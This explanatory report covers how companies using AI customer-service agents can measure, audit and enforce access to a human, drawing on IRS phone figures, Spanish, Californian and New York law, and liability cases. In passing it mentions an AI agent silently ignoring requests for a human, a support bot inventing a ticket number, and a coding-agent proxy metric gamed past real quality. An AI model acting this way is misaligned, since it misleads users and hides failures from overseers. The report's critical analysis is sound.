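The marketplace exactly meets its overall target, but speakers of the second language get late answers to 23% of their requests, compared with 3% for everyone else. They make only a tenth of the requests but receive 23 of the 50 late answers. The marketplace would fail if the target applied to each language separately.

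Spain's act requires companies to measure their service nationwide and doesn't expressly require separate figures for each language. But companies must also prove that they comply, and they would struggle to prove with a single national average that their service is non-discriminatory.

The marketplace should compare at least speakers of different languages and accents, older and younger people, disabled and non-disabled people, those who phone and those who use the app, and paying and non-paying users. It should also compare combinations of these groups, because an older person who speaks a minority language may face problems that don't show up when age and language are compared separately. Each comparison should include people who gave up and requests that the agent failed to recognize.

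For small groups, the marketplace should combine several months of results before drawing a conclusion. If it answers 17 of 20 requests from deaf users in time in one month, or 85%, that may be chance, because a service with a true rate of 95% would score that low or lower about one month in 13. The 77 out of 100 is far too low to be plausibly explained by chance.

Companies often don't know a user's race, accent or disability, and they shouldn't start recording such details about everyone just to run an audit. They have several other options:

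- The log already shows the language and channel that each person chose.
- Testers can present the same case at similar times of day in different languages, accents or dialects, as UnidosUS did with English and Spanish.
- The company can ask people about themselves after their cases close, if answering is voluntary and the triage software never sees the answers. It should also ask people who gave up, or it will miss those it served worst.
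- It can compare neighborhoods using census figures, though a difference between neighborhoods doesn't show how it treated any one person.

Outsiders can run the tests too, as Harvey and colleagues did with only an ordinary Amazon account. They imitated dialects with software because it was cheap, but they recommend recruiting real speakers where possible.

### Software that asks on a user's behalf

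People can increasingly have their own AI software contact a company, wait in the queue and alert them when an employee answers. This could make access much more equal. A cashier who can't stay on hold during her shift could have software wait for her, and someone who can't speak could have it read their typed replies aloud. Neither the Spanish nor the California act has a specific rule for requests made through a customer's own AI software.

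Software can wait in a queue indefinitely, which puts people who wait in person at a disadvantage. Suppose half of the marketplace's 60 hourly requests come from people who have such software, and they begin to ask twice as often because asking takes no effort. Requests rise to 90 an hour, but the 17 staff can handle only 85. After eight hours, about 40 people are waiting, and a newcomer faces a delay of 28 minutes. As people who wait in person start to hang up, the staff would mostly serve those whose software stays on the line.

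The marketplace shouldn't ban the software, because a ban would also shut out people who can't manage without it. Some of the extra requests would come from people with real problems who used to give up, and the marketplace ought to hire staff for them. It can manage the rest with a few rules. A request from a user's software starts the response clock like any other, and each account is still limited to one place in the queue. When an employee answers, the user has two minutes to join, unless she has authorized the software to speak for her because of a disability or language barrier.

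The marketplace can also remove most of the software's advantage by offering every user a callback when her turn in the queue comes, so she doesn't need software to wait on the line for her.

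## Measuring whether the commitment is kept

Suppose that 1,000 people try to reach a human at the marketplace in one month. The AI agent fails to register 120 of the requests, so those people never join the queue. Another 80 join it and give up after more than three minutes. Staff answer the remaining 800, and 768 of those get an answer within three minutes. (The marketplace's figures in this section are illustrative, as before.)

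The marketplace reports that it answered 96% of people in time (768 of 800). But 1,000 people wanted a human, so the true figure is 76.8%, and the other 23.2% got a late answer or none.

The 96% figure is correct for people who reached an employee, but it leaves out everyone the marketplace failed most badly. Adding the 80 people who gave up, which the marketplace can do from its own log, lowers the figure to 87.3% (768 out of 880). Adding the other 120 is harder because the log has no record that they asked.

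If the 32 people who got late answers had hung up instead, the reported figure would have risen to 100%.

### What to count

Each measure needs a stated numerator and denominator, and the denominator usually causes the problems. The table assumes that the agent had 10,000 conversations that month, that 100 people needed a human but didn't ask for one, and that the detection software found 60 of them.

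| Measure | What to count | Out of | Marketplace's result | How to improve it without helping anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests met in time | People a qualified employee answered within the limit | Everyone who asked for a human | 768 of 1,000 (76.8%) | Leave out people who never got through |
| Unrecognized requests | Requests the agent did not register | Everyone who asked for a human | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | Stop looking for them |
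| Abandonment | People who gave up in the queue | Everyone who joined the queue | 80 of 880 (9.1%) | Keep people out of the queue |
| Missed escalations | People who asked for or needed a human and did not get one | Everyone who asked for or needed one | 240 of 1,100 (21.8%) | Define "needed" narrowly |
| Repeat contact | Conversations after which the person came back about the same problem within seven days | All conversations | 1,500 of 10,000 (15%) | Make it harder to come back |
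| Time to resolution | Time from the first request until the decision takes effect | All cases, including those still open | Varies by type of case | Close cases early |

Several attempts by the same person count as one. People who hang up within three minutes should be reported separately, because staff still had time to keep the commitment.

Time to resolution is easy to distort by leaving out open cases. If the marketplace finishes eight of ten suspension reviews in two days each and leaves the other two open for a month, the average for finished reviews is still two days. The marketplace should publish the number of overdue cases beside the average.

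Many call centers also measure first-contact resolution, the share of calls in which the employee solves the problem without a transfer, an escalation or a second call. For simple problems, this is a better measure than speed. But it would count against an employee who rightly passed a suspended seller's case to a reviewer, so the marketplace shouldn't use it for cases that need a review.

### How the American tax agency reached 88%

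The telephone figures that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has published for many years show how much results depend on what an organization counts. *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times* (2025), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined the 2024 filing season, when most Americans submit their tax returns. The IRS had reported an 88% "level of service" and an average wait of three minutes.

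Those figures covered 33 telephone lines. When TIGTA included the agency's other 27 staffed lines, the level of service fell to 63% and the average wait rose to eight minutes. The level of service on the original 33 lines also varied by season. It was only 65% over the full fiscal year, with a low of 48% in June.

The wait figure was also flawed because the IRS counted each transfer as a new wait. If a caller waited three minutes, reached the wrong employee and then waited another 15, the IRS would record two waits averaging nine minutes, although she had waited 18. TIGTA found that staff had transferred about a third of calls without resolving them.

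The level of service has a denominator problem like the marketplace's. According to Customer Experience Dive, the IRS divided the calls its employees answered by the calls routed to them, which leaves out callers who were never routed to an employee. Employees answered only 31% of all calls. The Hill's *IRS phone service is falling behind* describes a similar gap a year earlier, when the agency reported a 75% level of service to Congress but its employees answered 29% of calls.

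The 31% isn't a fair measure of failure either, because some callers only wanted to know when their refund would arrive and may have been happy with a recording. The share of people who wanted an employee and got one probably lies between the two figures, but they aren't enough to work out where.

TIGTA recommended publishing results for all phone lines throughout the year. The IRS refused, arguing that the level of service doesn't measure what callers experience and that wait times for other lines would confuse the public. The second objection is weak, since a caller to one of those lines, where waits averaged 17 to 19 minutes, would be more confused by hearing that the average was three minutes.

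The target also seems to have made other services worse. Don't Mess With Taxes, a tax blog, quotes Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers' interests inside the IRS. She wrote that the agency had moved resources to meet "ambitious but arbitrary goals" and as a result neglected its other phone lines and paper correspondence. The Hill reports that employees spent over a million working hours a year waiting for the phone to ring. Answering quickly requires some idle time, as the marketplace's 17 staff show, but at the IRS it left less staff time for people who had written letters.

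The IRS met its target partly by improving the service and partly because the target left out so much. Putting extra staff on the phones in the busiest months did help callers. The IRS was also not cheating in the usual sense, since it disclosed from fiscal year 2024 that the figure covered its "main" lines.

The IRS replaced the measure on January 26, 2026, after using it for more than two decades. Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service* includes the agency's explanation that the new measure adds live chats to the old calculation. The IRS also planned a broader measure, due by October 1, that would include paper cases and so give managers less reason to neglect the mail. But the Taxpayer Advocate Service wants the measure to include whether the agency solved the taxpayer's problem, because the agency may close a case without solving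 it.

The marketplace could make the same mistake by rewarding managers for fast answers to suspended sellers while written appeals pile up. Jarmak, writing about coding agents, illustrates how a substitute measure can keep rising after independently measured quality has peaked. The marketplace should therefore compare its own figure with one its managers do not control. If the log shows 96% month after month while outside testers get through only 77% of the time, the log is wrong or incomplete.

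### Reading the complete log

To find the 120 missed requests, someone outside the customer service team has to read conversations in which the agent recorded no request for a human. There are 9,120 of these (10,000 minus the 880 with a recorded request), so only about 1.3% contain a missed request. A random sample of 500 would contain about seven, too few for a good estimate.

Jarmak describes the same difficulty with rare defects. If 20 of 1,000 items are defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two defective items, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The remedy is to sample likely failures more heavily and then adjust the results for the oversampling.

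At the marketplace, software could pick out conversations in which the user mentioned a person, repeated herself or left abruptly. Suppose it finds 600. A reader checks 200 of them at random and finds 38 missed requests, which suggests about 114 in the whole group. The reader also checks 200 of the other 8,520 conversations and finds none. With a sample that small, there could still be more than 100 missed requests among the 8,520, so the reader should check more of those conversations. An AI model could also read every conversation, with people checking a sample of its answers, but it should be separate from the agent that missed the requests.

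The log should also record which side ended each conversation. The IRS distinguishes callers who hang up before they join a queue from those who hang up while waiting. But it told the Taxpayer Advocate Service that when a call drops during a conversation, it can't reliably tell whether the caller, the employee or a technical fault ended it.

Even a complete log leaves out people who never managed to start a conversation. Natalia Garcia, who was locked out of the account she needed to appeal, might not have appeared in one.

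### Test contacts by outsiders

A consumer group or regulator can measure the marketplace's response times without access to its log by asking for a human and timing the answer. Testers should do this at random times, weighted by real demand, so if a fifth of real requests arrive on Monday mornings, a fifth of the tests should too. Testing only on quiet afternoons would make the service look faster than it is.

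The usual margin of error for such a test, at 95% confidence, is approximately

$$\text{margin}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the true share answered in time and *n* is the number of test contacts. With *p* at 0.95 and *n* at 200, the square root is about 0.0154, so the margin is about 0.030, or three percentage points. A service that really answers 95% in time will usually score between 92% and 98%.

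Two hundred tests are more than enough to show that the marketplace's 96% figure is too high. At a true rate of 76.8%, testers would expect about 154 timely answers, with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points.

Smaller failures are harder to catch. Suppose the testers raise an alarm if at least 16 of their 200 contacts get a late answer or none. A service that answers exactly 95% of contacts on time would set off the alarm by chance about 4% of the time. A service at 90% would set it off about 86% of the time, but one at 93% only about a third of the time. Reducing the margin of error to one point would take about 1,800 contacts, since halving the margin requires four times as many.

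Testers can also use their test requests to check the log. After the month ends, they give the marketplace the times of their 200 requests and ask to see the matching entries. If 24 are missing, the agent is probably failing to log about 12% of real requests too, give or take 4.5 percentage points.

A company that can recognize testers may treat them better than everyone else, so testers should use ordinary accounts and vary their wording. Some of them should be people who would struggle with the agent. Testing the route for suspended sellers is harder because the tester needs a suspended account. The marketplace could let an auditor set up some seller accounts for the agent to suspend, without telling the support staff which ones. Otherwise, a consumer group could ask real suspended sellers to record their attempts to reach a human.

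Response times don't show whether the employee helped the caller. National Taxpayers Union's *New Report on Poor IRS Service* reports that TIGTA monitored 200 calls in the 2025 filing season and found critical shortcomings in 52 of them, or 26%. If the sample was random, the margin of error is about six percentage points. Those callers had all reached an employee, so a measure based only on waiting times would have counted any of their calls that were answered promptly as successes.

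### Asking the people who gave up

Satisfaction surveys usually go to people at the end of a call, so they miss anyone whose call ends early. The IRS surveys callers this way, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service objects that the results leave out unsuccessful contacts. It suggests letting callers sign up for a survey and leave their contact details at the start, so they can respond even if the call is cut off.

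The marketplace could write to a random sample of people whose conversations ended without reaching a human. It should ask whether they wanted a person, whether they asked for one, why they stopped, and whether they still have the problem. These questions are more useful than one about how satisfied they were with the chatbot.

Low response rates limit what a survey can show. If the marketplace writes to 1,000 people, 100 reply and 30 of those wanted a human, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 93%, depending on the 900 who didn't answer. People who are still angry may be more likely to reply, or they may have given up on the company and be less likely to. Phoning a random sample of those who didn't reply would narrow the range. Even without those calls, the replies can show the causes of failures that are only counted in the log, such as a button that didn't appear on older phones.

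Article 18.2 of Spain's customer service act bars companies from running satisfaction surveys before they have resolved the customer's complaint, according to BOE. This sensibly stops a company from collecting good ratings while the customer is still hopeful, but it may also stop the company from surveying people who gave up with their complaint unresolved. A factual question such as "Did you reach a person?" arguably isn't a satisfaction survey, though a cautious company may want the regulator to confirm that.

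### Spain's annual audit

Spain has gone furthest in requiring companies to prove their figures. Under Article 21, a company must evaluate its customer service every year against the act's standards, including the three-minute limit. It must keep the documentation for at least five years, have it ready for the authorities by the end of the following March, and publish it on its website with the audit.

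Article 22 requires an annual audit by a firm approved by ENAC, Spain's national accreditation body. The company must give the auditor access to all the people, places, equipment and data the auditor needs. Companies below the act's size thresholds can do the evaluation and the audit every two years if their volume of complaints justifies it. Both articles exempt financial firms, which already face similar checks under their own rules.

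The auditor must verify that each measurement is within 5% of its true value (not five percentage points). If the true figure is 76.8%, a company could report up to about 80.6%. The marketplace's 96% overstates the true figure by 25%, so it would fail.

It would fail, however, only if the auditor counted the right people. An auditor who accepted the log as complete would calculate 87.3% and still reject the 96%, which is 10% higher. One who counted only people who had reached an employee would find no error. The act sets its target for "requests" for a person, so leaving out requests that the bot ignored seems hard to justify, but the auditor has to look for them.

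The tolerance also weakens the 95% target. A company that answered 90.5% of requests in time could report 95% and stay within the permitted error. Regulators could solve this by requiring companies to publish the estimated error beside each figure.

Another weakness is that the company chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor that is too lenient could lose its accreditation, and publishing the audit lets journalists and consumer groups compare it with their own tests. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, advises companies to make sure they can measure requests for a person made through menus, chatbots and web forms. It is too early to know how well any of this works, because the first full year of results probably won't appear before early 2028.

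### New York City's proposed records

New York City's proposed rule on automated customer service relies more on records. Companies would have to keep machine-readable records for at least three years, according to the National Law Review. WilmerHale says these would include logs of every covered interaction, the notices given at the start, annual totals, and proof of the alternatives offered for reaching a human. Infobae also lists the contracts and licenses for the automated system, which an investigator could use to check whether the supplier earned more when fewer people reached a human.

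The format matters because an investigator can search machine-readable records for every conversation in which a user typed "agent" and no transfer followed, while doing the same with a million scanned pages would be impractical.

Brinsa describes two of the annual totals: the number of automated interactions that the company resolved without a transfer to a human, and the number involving a customer who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second is a useful check on the first, since someone who comes back the next day probably didn't have her problem solved. Brinsa points out that it still misses customers who gave up for good. It also misses anyone who returns on the fourth day, so the marketplace's seven-day window is safer.

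### The privacy cost of keeping transcripts

A complete log is also a large store of private information. Someone disputing a refund may mention an illness, and a suspended seller may upload her passport. If the marketplace's agent has 10,000 conversations a month, three years of logs would hold 360,000 conversations, and a single breach could expose them all.

Deleting the transcripts early would protect people's privacy, but it would also destroy the best evidence of unrecognized requests. Under Spain's act, for example, a company may record a phone complaint only with the customer's express consent, and must keep the recording or a transcript at least until it has told the customer the outcome. An auditor who arrives months later may therefore find that the company still has the five years of documentation but no longer has the recordings or transcripts.

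The marketplace can reduce the conflict by keeping different records for different periods. Times, request numbers and outcomes reveal relatively little, so it could keep them for five years. It could delete most full transcripts after 90 days if an independent reader has first drawn a random sample and removed names and documents from it. It should keep transcripts in open disputes until those disputes end. If New York's final rule requires businesses to keep complete transcripts for three years, the marketplace would have to do so for customers there, but it could still encrypt them and limit who may open them.

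### A public report form for the marketplace

The marketplace's monthly report should fit on one page. It should give counts as well as percentages so that readers can check the arithmetic. A downloadable file should break down the same figures by language, channel and other groups. The form below covers the month described earlier.

**Human access report for the month**

| People who asked for a human | Suspended sellers | Everyone else | All | Our promise |
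|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked, by any route | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | |
| Our AI agent missed the request (estimate) | 10 | 110 | 120 | None |
| Gave up within three minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Gave up after more than three minutes | 5 | 75 | 80 | |
| Reached a person | 85 | 715 | 800 | |
| Reached a person within three minutes | 83 | 685 | 768 | |
| Share of all who asked | 83% | 76% | 76.8% | 95% |
| Longest wait for an answer | 9 minutes | 24 minutes | 24 minutes | 15 minutes |

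| Decisions | Made | Reviews due | Finished on time | Late or overdue | Changed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers suspended | 240 | 60 | 57 | 3 | 15 | Two working days |
| Large refunds refused | 300 | 90 | 88 | 2 | 27 | Five working days |
| Fraud flags that blocked a payment | 200 | 200 | 196 | 4 | 120 | One working day |

- People who asked for or needed a human and did not get one (estimate): 240 of 1,100
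- Conversations followed by another about the same problem within seven days: 1,500 of 10,000
- Booked calls made on time: 38 of 40
- Test contacts by an outside group: 200, of which we answered 154 within three minutes (77%, give or take six points)
- Test contacts missing from our log: 24
- Compensation for late suspension reviews: $350 to three sellers
- Outages that paused our time limits: none
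- Changes since last month in how we count: none
- Name of the auditor and date of the last audit: ________

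## Enforcing the commitment and assigning responsibility

In the month that the marketplace reported on, 232 of the 1,000 people who asked for a human got a late answer or none, and three suspended sellers waited too long for a review. The AI agent's supplier may have caused some of these failures, and an outside call center may have caused others. But a seller who has lost a week's income needs to know who owes her an answer. (The marketplace's figures in this section are illustrative, as before.)

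### Who answers to the user

The marketplace should answer to her, because it chose both suppliers and she has no contract with either of them.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held an airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

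Moffatt had a screenshot and a loss that was easy to calculate. Daniel Fisk Bennett, who was given an invented ticket number by a support bot, mainly lost time, which is harder to value in money. The tribunal's decision in Moffatt's case also doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than an action by the software. Still, a company that is responsible for its chatbot's advice can hardly deny responsibility for an account suspension that its AI agent carried out.

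A warning that "AI can make mistakes" may sometimes help a company in court. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The court's reasons included OpenAI's warnings and the journalist's disbelief of the claim. A buyer who asks a marketplace about its refund policy has much better reason to believe the answer, so the same warning should count for less in that case.

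A proposed New York City rule on automated customer service would stop businesses from avoiding responsibility by blaming their technology, according to the National Law Review. The city's consumer agency and two others had already taken that position in an October 1, 2026 enforcement policy statement, which The Legal 500 describes as covering algorithms and AI generally.

Outsourcing the call center doesn't relieve a company of responsibility. Spain's customer service act applies whether the company or a third party runs the service (Article 2.3 of the BOE text). In California, a contractor's employee can count as the human the customer reaches, but the large business must still ensure that one is provided.

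The marketplace can then recover the money from whichever supplier was at fault, if its contracts allow that. It will need the supplier's complete logs to prove that the agent ignored a request, so the contract should guarantee access to them. The marketplace should also check whether the contract caps the supplier's liability, because a supplier that owes at most one month's fees has little to lose from a long failure.

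Users may sometimes be able to sue the supplier as well. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant accused a maker of hiring software of discrimination. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, since they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting candidates. That early ruling rests on employment law and did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, but a supplier whose software suspends sellers might face a similar argument.

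The marketplace should make one named executive responsible for the guarantee. Britain's financial regulators use this approach for banks, and can penalize a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. WilmerHale reports that New York City's consumer agency has shown it is willing to pursue individuals. The marketplace's executive needs control over the staffing budget and the agent's settings. If the marketplace names its head of customer service while the fraud team controls the agent, she will take the blame for suspensions she can't prevent.

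### What each law makes the company prove

California, New York City and Spain all threaten companies with penalties, but they differ in how much an enforcer must prove first:

| | California's act | New York City's proposed rule | Spain's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Public prosecutors | The city's consumer agency | Consumer authorities, or financial supervisors for financial firms |
| Proof | The act doesn't specify who must prove good faith | A company that offers no specified route to a human has to rebut a presumption of deception | The company must prove that it complied |
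| Penalty | Up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500, plus restitution | Fines under general consumer law, from €150 to €1 million or more |

In New York, the agency would only have to show that a company used an automated system without giving consumers a specified way to reach a human. The law would then presume that the practice was deceptive and unconscionable unless the company showed otherwise, perhaps with evidence that its transfer button had failed for an hour. This rebuttable presumption wouldn't help much against a company that has a working button but a very slow queue.

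New York also cannot impose its higher fines right away. According to Infobae, the $3,500 fine for a third or later violation requires an earlier penalty under the same provision within the previous two years. If the city treated each of the marketplace's 120 ignored requests as a first violation, the fines would total $63,000. Restitution, which repays affected customers, would be extra.

Spain's rule helps most when records are missing. Suppose a buyer asked for a person at 10:02 and nobody answered, but the marketplace's log has no record of her request. In Spain, the marketplace must show that it complied (Article 4.7), which is hard to do with an incomplete log. A prosecutor in California would first have to find evidence of the request.

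An earlier version of California's bill would have let the attorney general adopt regulations, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The final text contains no such power, so courts will have to decide what good faith requires and whether 100 late answers count as one violation or 100.

Spain's Article 23 relies on the penalties in its general consumer law, which depend on the seriousness of the violation. Authorities can exceed the usual maximum, up to a multiple of the illegal profit. A fixed fine may be trivial to a large company, so linking the penalty to profit makes understaffing less attractive.

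### What would defeat a good-faith defense

A good-faith defense excuses a company that made a genuine and reasonable effort but still failed. California's test depends on the standards a company uses, so a company that writes a careful staffing policy and then ignores it shouldn't qualify.

Suppose two companies each answer only 80% of requests within 15 minutes and offer no appointments to the rest. The first hired enough people, but a third of them caught the flu. The second company's manager read a forecast that 13 staff would leave a fifth of callers waiting too long, and approved the plan to save money. The second company should lose an enforcement case, even though its response times match the first's, because its manager knowingly accepted the delays.

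A prosecutor could look for several kinds of evidence against it:

- a staffing forecast showing that managers expected to miss the limit
- a test in which a new menu made more people give up, followed by a decision to keep the menu
- bonuses or supplier payments that rose when fewer people reached a human
- months of late answers with no change in staffing
- appointments that the company repeatedly booked and missed

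Companies hold most of this evidence, which partly supports a complaint from the industry group CalChamber (2026). Its May letter said it was unclear how the attorney general would measure or audit a good-faith effort. A prosecutor can demand documents once an investigation begins but may not know which company to investigate. Outside tests could help, since a high rate of late answers would justify a closer look.

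The defense could also discourage companies from making forecasts that might later embarrass them. Courts can limit this effect by treating the lack of a forecast as evidence against the company. A company that never worked out how many people it needed would struggle to show that its standards were designed to meet a 15-minute limit.

### Whether users should be able to sue

California's act gives users no right to sue under it, but they may be able to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful" business practices. The National Law Review warns retailers that plaintiffs could base such a claim on a breach of the act. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's Supreme Court allowed a similar claim based on a federal banking law that no longer let customers sue under it. The California act also expressly preserves remedies under other laws.

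However, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and can generally recover only what the company took from her. Someone who waited 40 minutes and then got her refund probably has no claim. The buyer with the broken laptop did lose $900, but she would have to show that the loss resulted from having no access to a human rather than from the refusal itself.

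New York City is considering a much broader right. The POWER Act, a bill introduced in October 2026, would let injured people and nonprofit organizations sue over unfair, deceptive, abusive or unlawful business practices. Ballard Spahr's *New York City’s Proposed POWER Act* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- Plaintiffs could claim their actual losses and $2,500 per violation, with no overall cap.
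- A company that lost would pay the plaintiff's reasonable legal fees.
- Plaintiffs would have to give ten business days' notice before suing, but fixing the problem in that time apparently would not protect the company.
- Some very small, independent businesses would be exempt.

Because the bill covers "unlawful" practices, a breach of the city's chatbot rule could support a claim if both proposals become law. The marketplace's 120 ignored requests might then cost it $300,000 for one month, compared with $63,000 in first-time fines.

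Lawyers disagree about how much harm a plaintiff would have to show. Holland & Knight's *New York City Introduces POWER Act* (2026) warns that a plaintiff could sue without proving actual injury. Legal 500's *Enhanced Protections May Be Coming For New York City Consumers* (2026) says the bill does require an injury, but defines it broadly enough to include lost time. The difference may matter little in practice, because under either reading a New Yorker who waited days for a nonexistent ticket, as Bennett did, could have a claim.

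Supporters think private lawsuits would make up for agencies' limited resources. Hagen-Smith (2026), in *Economic Liberties Applauds Mayor Mamdani's Power Act*, welcomes the prospect of New Yorkers and groups such as tenants' unions suing companies themselves. The Manhattan Chamber of Commerce fears that small businesses would face lawsuits over standards the bill doesn't define. Holland & Knight adds that the bill could make it harder to do business in the city.

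The objection about vague standards is fair for a word like "unfair," but weaker for the city's one-step transfer. The lack of a cap on total claims is a bigger problem. An accidental software fault that hid the button from 10,000 users for a day could expose the marketplace to $25 million in claims, however quickly it fixed the fault. But if a fix within ten days were a complete defense, a company could ignore the rule until someone complained. The council could instead reduce the $2,500 for companies that promptly correct the problem and compensate everyone affected.

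Even a broad right to sue may not get many users into court. American companies often require customers to accept private arbitration and give up class actions, and the US Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* in 2011. A nonprofit that has never accepted the marketplace's terms might not be bound by such a clause. The bill was still in committee on November 4, and WilmerHale listed it as pending on November 17.

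### Compensation without a lawsuit

A suspended seller is unlikely to sue over three days' delay. Automatic compensation would pay her without a claim.

British telecoms companies already do this under a voluntary scheme that Ofcom, the communications regulator, launched in 2019. From April 2025, participating broadband and landline companies paid £9.98 for each day a fault lasted beyond two full working days, £6.24 for each day a new service was delayed, and £31.19 for a missed engineer's appointment. The rates rise with inflation each April, so the daily payment for a fault is now slightly more than £10. Customers have to report the fault but don't have to ask for the money.

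Ofcom's scheme doesn't cover waits for customer service, but the marketplace could copy its design, treating missed callbacks like missed engineer visits and late reviews like late repairs. The marketplace's $350 in compensation is $50 a day for seven days of delay. If a suspended seller usually makes $100 in profit a day on $400 of sales, $50 covers only half her loss. But if an hour-long review costs the marketplace $30 in wages, compensating her for even one day's delay costs more than doing the review on time.

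The marketplace should compensate the seller for the delay whether or not the seller wins the appeal. Otherwise it would save money by rejecting appeals it was late to decide. It could make an exception for proven fraud, as long as someone independent checks a sample of those cases.

Automatic payments depend on the log, so they would miss the 120 people whose requests the agent never registered. Those people need a simple way to claim payment with a screenshot or a call record. The marketplace could also search its transcripts each month for ignored requests and pay the people who made them.

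If the marketplace disputes a claim, an ombudsman or similar body can decide it without a court. In the EU, a suspended seller can take her case to a certified dispute body under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. The platform pays the body's fees if the seller wins, but the decision doesn't bind the platform. A final decision by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service does bind the company if the customer accepts it. The service also charges companies for most cases after the first few, whoever wins. These fees give companies a reason to settle valid complaints early, but may also lead them to pay some complaints without merit.

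Spain's act requires companies to tell customers about these out-of-court options before the customers sign a contract. If a dispute arises, a company that doesn't take part in any of them must tell the customer which bodies she can turn to. But outside bodies often take weeks or months, so they work better for recovering lost income than for reopening an account in time for the weekend.

### Deciding for the user when the deadline passes

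Under the strictest remedy, the user would win automatically if the marketplace missed its deadline. The seller's account would reopen after two working days even if nobody had reviewed it. The marketplace would no longer benefit from delay, and the seller would not have to find a regulator or lawyer.

American banks follow a similar rule for disputed electronic payments. Regulation E generally gives a bank ten business days to investigate a customer's report of an error. The bank can take up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money, which it can reclaim if it finds no error. It gets more time for new accounts.

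The obvious problem is that criminals could deliberately overload the reviewers to commit fraud. Suppose they request reviews of 500 suspended accounts at once. The marketplace's ten reviewers can finish 120 cases in two working days, so at least 380 would miss the deadline. If 380 accounts reopened with full access to payments and the criminals stole $1,000 through each, they would take $380,000. Honest sellers would also have to wait behind them for a review.

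The marketplace can prevent most of this by making the default provisional and holding the seller's earnings until a human finishes the review, so that it can still refund her buyers.

The marketplace's monthly report allows a rough estimate of whether this default is worthwhile. Reviewers changed 15 of 60 suspensions, so suppose a quarter of late cases involve honest sellers and the rest involve fraudsters. Reopening an honest seller's account saves her $100 in profit per day, an average of $25 per late case. If each fraudster costs the marketplace $20 per day in refund handling, the average cost is $15 per late case, so the default does more good than harm. If the marketplace also released the earnings and each fraudster stole $1,000 per day, the average cost would be $750.

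Some accounts still shouldn't reopen automatically. Accounts with no completed sales could wait longer, because they have little legitimate trade to protect and criminals can create them easily. When a seller is suspected of selling counterfeit medicines, the executive responsible for the guarantee should have to decide by the deadline whether to reopen the account.

A refund is harder to reverse because the buyer may spend it. In the marketplace's report, two of 90 reviews of large refunds were late, so someone making a false $900 claim could expect to gain about $20 on average from automatic payment of late cases. If the marketplace fell so far behind that half the reviews were late, the average gain would rise to $450 and attract more fraud. The marketplace could pay automatically only when the buyer has a long record of honest purchases, and have a manager decide all other late cases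 the next day.

### Whether regulators can keep up

A person who relies on a regulator may wait far longer than she would for the marketplace. In March 2026, a deputy commissioner of New York City's consumer agency testified that complaints took six months to become investigations, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani’s Regulatory War on Delivery Apps Under Threat Amid Budget Crunch*. A seller losing $100 of profit a day would lose about $18,000 before the investigation began.

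The agency also faced new work on cases much like hers. The city had passed laws to stop delivery and ride-hailing apps from removing workers without cause. Commissioner Samuel Levine said the agency would need 34 new employees to enforce the delivery law and 170 to enforce the ride-hailing law. The mayor's preliminary budget included none of these positions and would have cut the agency's funding from $81.7 million to $74.7 million. Levine's deputy said that without more money, the agency couldn't even set up a web portal for workers' complaints.

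The agency's position has improved since then. By November, WilmerHale reported that the mayor had expanded its budget and staff and that it had a new research and analytics division. In September the city announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over labor violations, with more than $115 million going directly to workers, according to El Diario NY's *Alcaldía busca ampliar las demandas contra empresas por prácticas injustas* (2026). The agency can evidently win a very large case, but that doesn't mean it can help one seller quickly. The six-month figure may also be out of date, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

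Regulators with limited staff should probably focus on patterns of violations rather than individual complaints. One investigator with subpoena power and searchable logs could find all 120 of the marketplace's ignored requests at once, while handling 120 separate complaints would occupy the agency for months. Individual sellers would rely on automatic compensation and the provisional default, and the regulator would check that the marketplace was providing both.

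### Comparing fines with wages

A company may compare the cost of hiring enough people with the penalty for not hiring them. The result depends heavily on how courts count violations.

Suppose all the marketplace's users live in California and it offers no appointments. It has 13 staff answering 60 requests an hour for 12 hours a day, so 20% of people wait longer than 15 minutes. That comes to 52,560 late answers a year. Two more staff at $30 an hour would cut the share to about 1% and cost $262,800 a year. Suppose also that a court would accept 15 staff as a good-faith effort but not 13, and would impose the maximum penalty:

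| What counts as one violation | Maximum penalty for the year | Chance of a penalty at which hiring becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| The whole year's failure | $5,000 | None, because the fine is always cheaper |
| Each day with late answers | $3.6 million | About 7% |
| Each late answer | $526 million | About 0.05% |

A court is unlikely to impose a $526 million penalty for slow customer service, but the table shows why the marketplace's lawyers would argue that there was only one violation. The marketplace would probably start offering appointments, which may cost less than hiring two people.

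A fine based on profit avoids the problem of counting. If Spain fined a company four times what it saved by understaffing, hiring enough staff would be cheaper whenever the chance of being fined exceeded 25%. That is still a high chance for a regulator with many companies to watch.

Automatic compensation needs no prosecutor, and it can be much smaller than a fine because the company pays it for every late answer. The two extra employees would prevent about 50,000 late answers a year, so if compensation were about $5.30 per late answer, hiring them would cost less than paying it.
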